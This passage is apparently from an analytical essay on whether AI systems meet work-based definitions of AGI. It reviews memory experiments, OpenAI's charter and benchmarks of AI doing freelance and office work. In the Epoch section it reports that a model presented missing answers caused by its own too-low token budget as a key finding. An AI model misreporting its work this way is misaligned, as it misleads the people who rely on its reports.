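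Brockman replied that where memory is stored, whether in the weights, a scratchpad or something else, is a detail. He thinks the question is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, as people would expect of a real AI. He added that two years earlier people would have said agents needed very long contexts, but a scratchpad with shorter contexts had turned out to go "unreasonably far". Brockman has an interest in this conclusion, since his company sells agents that keep notes. But his reasoning is much the same as in the case of Otto's notebook, and its soundness does not depend on who makes the argument.

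A good test case is a bookkeeper with amnesia who wakes up every day remembering nothing since she qualified, and who reads her diary before starting work. Few people would deny that she is intelligent. She can reason about an invoice as well as anyone, and if the diary is good, her clients may never notice a problem. Her case supports Brockman and counts against any definition under which a zero for memory storage rules out general intelligence.

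She would still be at a disadvantage compared with a colleague who remembers. She has the same amount of time each day to read a diary that keeps getting longer. It contains only what she noticed and could put into words, so it leaves out much of the feel for a suspicious invoice that bookkeepers develop over the years. If an entry is wrong, she has no memory to check it against.

An agent with a file of notes has the same problems. It can read far faster than she can, but its notes take up context window space that it also needs for the job.

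Brockman's argument is sound, provided the system adapts as expected. If notes let an agent improve at a job the way a person does, it is hard to see why it should matter where the notes are stored. Experiments so far suggest that notes only partly allow this kind of improvement.

### Improvement with and without stored experience

The most useful experiments run the same model on the same tasks with and without its accumulated experience. Asawa and colleagues did this in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names, and earns more the fewer queries it uses. An agent that works out what the tables contain should need fewer queries as it goes on. They measure the benefit as follows:

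gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A gain of 100% would mean that experience had closed the whole gap to a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the full history of its earlier work in the context window. It gained 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with the notepad.

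Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepads, but GPT-5.4 did just as well with Mem0 as with the plain history, at 20.2%, and Claude Code, which uses compaction, came second overall with 23.9%. On three of the six tasks, even the best system learned very little. Agents often stuck to an early mistaken belief despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The models date from the first months of 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

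Tablan and colleagues found larger benefits from written lessons. Their agents handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. When the only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with Spark as without it. The ratio rose to 2.6 when the model also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With the same kind of corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

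These results come from the product's makers, and the test rewards remembering past work more than applying its lessons to new requests. The same 97 requests came up in every round, so an agent could improve by remembering the solution to a request it had already handled.

In a second experiment, each model received the lessons the other had written. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 points and Sonnet 5's by about 7, so a model can benefit from another model's experience. In this respect the lessons are more like a predecessor's handover notes than a memory, although people learn from handover notes too.

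Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compare retained experience with weight changes in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, 109 tasks across four settings, such as a single code repository or a single database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier, different tasks. The retained experience consisted of transcripts of past attempts. The weight changes went into a LoRA adapter, the kind of module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They trained the adapter either by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earned higher scores, or by self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that was given a successful attempt or feedback.

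| What changed as the agent worked | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, through self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights, through reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Context, and weights through reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

The transcripts added about 21 points, two and a half times as much as the better method of changing the weights. Self-distillation alone did slightly worse than no learning. At least in this experiment, changing the weights was neither necessary for learning from experience nor enough to guarantee it. The result may not hold for larger models or longer sequences of tasks, since each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks. In the setting with 44 tasks, reinforcement learning alone did very slightly better than the transcripts alone.

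The transcripts also made the agent less careful. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. A month of experience could similarly teach the bookkeeping agent to recognize a supplier and stop reading the invoice.

A model that relies on notes can also forget. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) took another small model, Qwen3-8B, through training stages on tool use, finance and biology. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. This raised performance on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared after the biology stage. Methods that trained the weights by distillation preserved more of what the model had learned. A harness could avoid this loss by saving the finance instructions, but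 it would then have to retrieve them at the right moment. *REM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, argues that this is difficult because the value of a recalled experience depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

*Continual Learning Exam* is the closest of these studies to a real job. Experts from a range of professions wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In one sequence, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip and later uses the list to patch the design and write a notice to customers. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.67% of the 600 assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 sequences.

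The low score can't establish poor learning, because one failed assignment ends the sequence and the remaining ones count as failures too. An agent that learned nothing and had an 80% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would complete only about 54% of the full sequence on average.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and *REM* also says that their experience rarely compounds in practice. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a test of this on professional work, which would compare an agent's performance with that of the same agent on the same assignments when its harness is reset before each new sequence.

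## The argument that a system is AGI if it can replace human workers

An employer choosing between a bookkeeper and a bookkeeping agent has little reason to ask whether the agent's notes count as real memory, as long as the books are right. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the work a system can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it. OpenAI has also used other wordings. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems", which drops the requirement of high autonomy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive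 Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did. But the charter's wording is still the one people usually argue about.

### From the employment test to the remote worker

The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress toward human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his sample of 22 jobs from an American job bank, including meeting planner, programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these. He replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too.

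Nilsson thought it enough to test whether we have the capability to automate the jobs, even if employers have not done so. *What is AGI?* (2013), by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, explains that this was partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) identifies key parallels between Nilsson's test and OpenAI's definition, but notes that OpenAI's does not explicitly emphasize generality. Any generality in OpenAI's definition has to come from the word "most" in "most economically valuable work".

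Later versions of the argument describe a single worker instead of a list of jobs. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a human hire, messages its colleagues, uses the company's software and works alone for weeks on large projects. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes after arriving, because it knew nothing about the company, could not work on anything for long and could not use a computer properly. A harness can partly address all three limitations. Miessler, in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, later declared that a "drop-in knowledge worker replacement" had arrived and credited an integration with the workplace chat program Slack, not a new model.

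The AI researcher Andrew Ng turned the idea into a test in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). The test subject, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-center operator and taking calls with regular feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Developers cannot tune their systems to the test, because the judge can choose any work and does not reveal it in advance.

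### The argument and its premises

The case for defining AGI by work runs roughly as follows:

1. Paid work draws on a broad sample of human abilities.
2. Employers pay for results, and it does not matter to them how the worker's mind produces those results.
3. Human workers use tools, so a system may use them too.
4. A system that employers could hire for most jobs, in place of people, must therefore have abilities about as broad as people's, which makes it general.

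*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says a practical reason for liking this argument is that it ties an abstract debate to what happens to people's work, which society cares about and can measure.

However, paid work is a biased sample. Nobody pays parents to raise their own children, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a definition based on economic value assumes that other work is worth less. This is a good reason not to make the definition a goal for society, but it is a weaker objection to the first premise, which only requires the sample to be broad. Paid work still includes many abilities that people also use for free, such as those of nannies, cooks and counselors.

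A more serious problem is that the sample doesn't test whether a system can learn a new job. ARC Prize's objection to economic definitions applies here, since developers can train a system for each job on a known list. Ng's test avoids much of this problem because the judge can pick an obscure job and include a training period.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* disputes the second premise, arguing that economic value "is not a cognitive property". A system can displace a worker because it is cheap or works on a huge scale, without matching the worker's thinking. Ticket machines, for example, have no knowledge of travel but still replaced clerks. A defender can reply that low cost explains a few replacements but would not enable a system to do most jobs, at least if the employer insists on work of equal quality.

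But employers can only pay for results they can judge. A patient who cannot check a diagnosis relies on the doctor's training and reputation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that machines replace people where the work is easy to measure, however much skill it takes. If so, a system could take over a lot of easily measured work without showing much about its ability to do the rest. A longer trial would help, because bad diagnoses eventually show up in patients' health, but few employers would want to run one.

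Miessler's announcement is a difficult case for the third premise, because connecting a model to Slack does not seem to make it more intelligent. The best reply is that a new employee needs an account too. The comparison fails if engineers spend six months building special software around the model for each employer, because the engineers are then doing the adapting that employers expect of a worker. The "drop-in" condition is therefore important, because a system that can start in any office with an ordinary login has to do its own adapting, which is much better evidence of generality.

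The charter's definition treats the ability to replace human workers as both sufficient and necessary for AGI. The first claim is fairly safe, but the second is much weaker. MIRI doubts that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, yet people have general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by describing their standard as human-level AI rather than economy-level AI, since no well-educated adult has the know-how of the whole workforce. MIRI answers that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly any of the exams if they spent a lifetime training for it, and that an AGI could train itself much faster, which would make the employment test an indirect test of learning.

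### What "most", "work" and "outperform" leave open

Even someone who accepts all four premises must decide what three words in the charter's definition mean before applying it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes the charter for not specifying which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, and what the cost and time limits are.

| Word | A lenient reading | A demanding reading |
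|---|---|---|
| Most | More than half of all tasks | More than 90% of jobs |
| Work | Jobs that people do at a computer | All paid jobs, including physical ones |
| Outperform | Customers prefer the result at its price | Better quality than a specialist's, without supervision |

Some forecasters read "most" strictly and set the threshold at 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. They count a job once a machine could do it, even if no one has adopted the machine. Todd reads the charter as requiring that you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. He argues that the human in this comparison is a specialist, because employers do not hire people at random.

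"Outperform" is perhaps the hardest of the three. AI Impacts, a research group, imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. If this AI does not count as human-level, machines could replace everyone without reaching human level. If it does, it is unclear how bad its haircuts could get before it no longer counted.

### Winning most tasks and no jobs

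Suppose the economy consists of ten jobs, each with ten tasks that pay equally, and a system is better than people at eight of the ten tasks in every job. It outperforms people at 80 of the 100 tasks, which earn 80% of all pay. But no employer can give it a whole job, so it scores zero if "most work" means most jobs. Another system might be better than people at every task in eight of the jobs and at none in the other two. It would also outperform people at 80% of the tasks, but it could take over eight whole jobs, so it would score 80% by either measure.

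Counting workers gives a different answer again. If all the tasks take the same time, the first system leaves two tasks in each job, or twenty in all. An employer who could combine these tasks would need only two of the ten workers, even though the system cannot fully do any of their jobs. Those two would each have to know parts of five occupations, though, and would also need time to check the system's work.

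Forecasts seem to depend heavily on this distinction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites expert surveys in which the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Respondents gave these dates before the advances of 2026, so the dates are outdated, but the gap suggests that respondents imagine very different things when asked about "every task" and "every job".

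Tests of AI on paid work mostly measure how well it does individual tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such benchmarks and found that every task comes as a single prompt, without the back-and-forth in which a real client explains what she wants. They conclude that AI that scored highly would change the jobs involved, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking, but would not automate them from end to end.

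Whole jobs are also harder because mistakes accumulate. In a 20-step job where any mistake spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting the whole job right. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance. To reach 95%, the system would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

A system can outperform a person on most of the tasks in a job and still be the worse choice for the job as a whole. Imagine a ten-step job in which a person gets every step right 97% of the time. The system gets eight steps right 99% of the time and the other two only 70% of the time. It gets the whole job right about 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the person.

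These figures hold only if mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, so they make long jobs look harder than they are. If the system in the 20-step job caught and fixed nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its success rate per step would rise to 99.5%, and it would get the whole job right about 90% of the time. A programming agent can often catch and fix its mistakes by running tests, which isn't possible for an agent that has already sent a client the wrong contract. Mistakes may also cluster in a few difficult jobs, in which case more of the other jobs would have none.

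### Hard cases

Machines have taken over a great deal of work without being general. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the economist David Autor notes that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, mostly because of new technologies such as automated machinery. Engineers could in principle go on to build a separate narrow program for every job.

The charter does not rule out such a collection, since it refers to "systems" in the plural. MIRI describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of its day, and says it would not have general intelligence because it could not necessarily solve unfamiliar problems or transfer what it learned from one field to another. Such a collection would probably fail at whole jobs, because most jobs involve unplanned problems. If it handled those problems as well as people do, that would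 be good evidence that the collection as a whole was general.

However, an employer would have to be able to hire the collection as one system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-6 Astra. A more capable internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra formalized and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

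Another problem is that whether a system can replace workers depends partly on its cost. Suppose a system does an accountant's work perfectly but costs $500 an hour, while an accountant costs $50. Reynolds allows that a system could be generally intelligent and still economically useless for this kind of reason. Todd's milestone for remote work requires the system to cost no more than a skilled human, so this system would not reach it. If computing then became ten times cheaper, the system would reach the milestone with no change in its abilities.

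A cost condition helps predict employment. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) presents a model in which employers have a reason to speed up AI adoption once the cost of replacing workers falls to their wages. But cost does not belong in a definition of intelligence, because a lawyer does not become less intelligent when she raises her fees.

Todd sets aside tasks whose value depends on a human doing them, such as some kinds of art. This seems fair, but it can be hard to tell which jobs qualify. A couple may want a human counselor because they are paying partly to be understood by another person, or because they expect a machine to give worse advice. Only the first reason should exclude the job from the test. A reasonable rule would be to exclude work if customers would still want a person knowing the results were otherwise equal.

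If we don't exclude these jobs, the definition may never apply. As machines make everything else cheap, people could spend more and more of their money on human performers, coaches and companions. This work might eventually make up most of the economy by value. Machines would then fail to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", no matter how capable they were.

Jobs also change once machines do part of them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing the same things people did, so comparing AI with human ability may be a poor guide to how useful it will be. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of navigation apps, which find the route while the person still decides where to go. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, studied 832 types of American jobs from 1999 to 2019.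 They found that the job features that best predicted automation stayed the same over those years, but the jobs became more suitable for automation.

Adapting work to suit a machine can make the machine look more general than it is. MIRI describes how Google's engineers mapped roads in great detail before their driverless car used them. A car that depends on such maps could replace many drivers but be unable to drive on an unmapped road, as any of them could. Changes in jobs can also make a machine look less general than it is. If people keep only the parts of each job that machines do badly, a test based on current jobs gets harder every time machines improve. Using a fixed list of jobs from 2025 prevents this, but the list will gradually fill with obsolete jobs.

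### Why wages and adoption are ambiguous evidence

Looking at whether employers are actually replacing people doesn't avoid these problems, because a task may be technically automatable long before automation is cheap enough or organizations are ready for it, as *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* points out. Aschenbrenner expected that companies would have to do a lot of tedious work on procedures and infrastructure before they got much value from models short of a drop-in worker. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* calls the gap between what AI can do and how people use it a "capability overhang", and reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much of its thinking power as the typical user.

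Wages are even harder to interpret. Autor argues that automation also raises the value of the tasks that only workers can do. A bookkeeper who uses an AI agent for filing might earn more, because clients pay her mainly for her judgment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that pay for easily measured tasks will fall toward the cost of computing, while pay for the tasks that are hardest to automate will rise with the productivity of the whole economy. Average wages could therefore rise or fall while machines took over a large share of the work.

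Stable wages and employment therefore do not show that AI is unable to do people's jobs. But people who think AGI has arrived cannot just say that employers have not caught up yet, because that would explain any lack of replacement, even one caused by systems failing at the work. Layoffs do not prove that AI can do the jobs either. Employers may cut staff because they expect abilities that AI turns out not to have, or because they will accept worse work at a lower price.

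If a supposed drop-in worker has not replaced people, slow adoption is a weaker excuse than it would be for other technology, because such a system should need very little integration. If employers have had access to it for a year and still need months of engineering to use it, it is probably not a drop-in worker. Freelance work is a good test because, as Brand and Burnham note, freelance projects come with much less context than office work. A client can also give the next project to an agent without reorganizing a company. If most clients have tried both and still choose a person at the same price, the most likely explanation is that the person does the job better.

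## How far current systems can do people's jobs

In tests that resemble hiring, AI systems complete a large and fast-growing share of the projects that people do at a computer. The tests have not yet shown that a system can hold a job, and their results differ on how close the best systems are. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed two-fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. When a research institute tested the same model on work done by the institute's staff, the model did not meet the employee standard on any task.

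### Freelance projects

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index excludes physical work, jobs that involve working directly with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs whose results take a long time to judge.

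Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority of three reviewers settles each case. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
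| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The October 2026 score comes from Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, where GPT-6 Astra was one project behind Opus 5.5. The November score comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The article also cites the Center for AI Safety's estimate that the best score doubles every three months, and notes that this cannot continue because scores cannot exceed 100%.

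Better harnesses account for some of the rise in scores. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Each model had up to 24 hours and $50 per project, except Fable 5, which had $150. A second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The published scores do not separate the effect of this setup from that of the models.

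It is also unclear what a human would score on the RLI. If a second freelancer of equal skill redid every project, each would be equally likely to do the better job, so the second would match or beat the first in all of the ties and half of the other projects. That comes to 60% if 20% of projects are ties, and 90% if 80% are. Human parity is therefore somewhere between 50% and 100%, depending on how often reviewers judge two good pieces of work equal. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is below that range, though perhaps not by as much as the figure suggests.

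However, a professional who comes second has usually still delivered something the client can use. In the first round of tests, reviewers found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the AI's failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Others had corrupt files, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Newer failures are less crude. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing enough at first glance, but it had low-effort prongs that a jeweler's client would have rejected.

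### Professional documents and office software

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of occupations with smaller tasks. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks for 44 occupations, such as drafting a police department's report on buying new rifles. Other experts then blindly compared the models' work with people's. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 already came close to matching the professionals. The models did best when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, and worse in occupations that depend on relationships or on working out what a client really wants.

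OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This shows progress between the two models, but not whether either outperforms a human consultant.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from Berkeley, tests AI systems on professional workflows with verifiable outcomes. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every system, including Fable 5, failed the benchmark's hardest tier at launch. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on the current version's 122 public tasks, with a full pass on 45.9% of them and an average score of 77.4% with partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are three or four tasks behind, each in a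 different harness.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields by share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible for tracking frontier models, but testing a system against a definition that refers to "most economically valuable work" requires a sample of the whole economy, including fields where nobody would pay to use Fable 5.2.

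Two further benchmarks test whether systems can operate the software that office workers use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a similar score, 72.9%, for Fable 5.1. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Two months later, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, just behind Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

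These percentages are better read as evidence of whether a system could start an office job than of how it compares with a clerk. A system that cannot reliably use a company's software cannot start most office jobs, but all of them involve more than using software well. The percentages also don't show how a clerk would do on the same tasks, since a clerk might fail some of them too, or might finish them in five minutes.

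### The work of Epoch's own staff

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own employees' jobs, so it knows better than most testers what acceptable work looks like. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of experiments. Each model had about as much background as a new hire, its own workspace and a Google account, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

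In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored work by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. The models met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission.

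In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the models' token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A manager who read only the write-up could have published a false result. Finding a mistake like this requires someone who understands the experiment, even though fixing it takes little time.

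Epoch repeated its tests in November with six models, including two new releases. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

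No task met the standard partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October test, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once AI has mastered it, AI will fail all the tasks that remain, so the November result applies only to the remaining work at Epoch. Epoch is also a small employer with an unusual specialty, and it may hold its research reports to a higher standard than many companies do.

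### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a system can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as:

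P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so a model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour refers to the person's working time, not the model's, and many models finish such tasks in minutes.

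The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

An employer who needs reliable work should care more about the horizon at a higher success rate. In METR's 2025 results, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If the same ratio held for the 27-hour figure, the curve would give these horizons:

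| Required success rate | Length of task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 5½ hours |
| 95% | about 55 minutes |
| 99% | about 8 minutes |

The bottom two rows are rough because they depend on the far end of a fitted curve, where a few faulty tasks can change the result a lot. But they illustrate Marcus's argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that METR's charts, which are based on it, do not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He also attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters and harnesses instead of larger models, but this is not an objection under a definition that judges the whole system.

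Even the 50% figures are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the older set were long enough to challenge the newest models, so one or two extra successes could move the estimate by a day.

METR has listed ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work, which Witkin recounts in *Against the METR graph*. Software scores every task automatically, which rules out most questions of taste and judgment. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. Witkin also criticizes METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a rise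 in the time horizon from one hour to 27 hours is far too large to come from a poor choice of human participants, and it reflects real progress at programming. It is less clear whether the time horizon carries over to other work.

On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled freelancer, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they could finish in minutes coding or digital art that takes a person hours. A single number for task length is therefore a poor summary of what these systems can do outside software.

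### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own agents provide a check on time horizons in a field close to METR's. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

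According to the curve above, a system with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 87% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed about half that share. The comparison is loose because the two figures may concern different models and because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They might do the easy ones themselves or avoid delegating tasks they expect the agents to fail. But a gap this large suggests that researchers' actual requests are much harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length.

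Naam draws the same conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* from data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. His title is unfair to METR, whose chart is about the tasks it tested, but his criticism does apply to readers who treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work.

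OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by September they were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own. The researchers still choose the tasks and deal with the ones that fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated AI researcher as something the company aims to build, so OpenAI does not claim to have one already.

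### Running a shop

Running a business includes most of what METR's tasks leave out: other people with their own goals, money that can run out, and mistakes that can't be undone. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop for its employees. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner recounts what went wrong. The model sometimes invented the address for payments, so it could not receive the money. When employees began asking for tungsten cubes, it decided to stock metal objects without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also once told a customer that it would be waiting by the store in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

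Most of these failures could have been avoided without difficult reasoning. Any current model could explain why a shop should look up the price of tungsten before selling it. The problem was that nobody told the model running the shop when to check, and its customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had no reason to protect it from its mistakes.

That model is now several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about Fable 5.2. Newer systems can keep a long project on course. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage and login screen. This would be a very large project for a human team. But agents can test the code at every stage of such a project, and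 they don't have to deal with customers pressing for discounts.

### Why the measures disagree

The measures differ in what they ask for and in who decides whether the system succeeded:

| Measure | Source of the tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Upwork freelancers' projects | Reviewers would accept the work in place of the freelancer's | 41.3% of projects |
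| GDPval (2025) | Professionals in 44 occupations | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | Close to parity |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional workflows with verifiable outcomes | The system passes the whole task | 45.9% of tasks |
| Epoch's test | Epoch's own work | The work meets the standard for an employee | No tasks |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers | Half of the attempts succeed | Tasks of up to 27 hours |
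| OpenAI's internal estimate | Requests from its researchers | The agent finishes without help | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |

Much of the disagreement comes from how well defined the tasks are. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering in public code repositories. AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on projects that would take people several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model when the benchmark launched, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Models had to narrow the problem down themselves, as managers often expect employees to do, whereas a software benchmark does this for them.

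Scores are much higher when unfinished tasks earn partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam with partial credit and 45.9% without it. Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's requirements but completed none of the tasks to the employee standard. The partial-credit figures help predict how much time an expert would save by starting from the AI's draft, but an employer who wants to do without the expert needs the figures for fully completed tasks.

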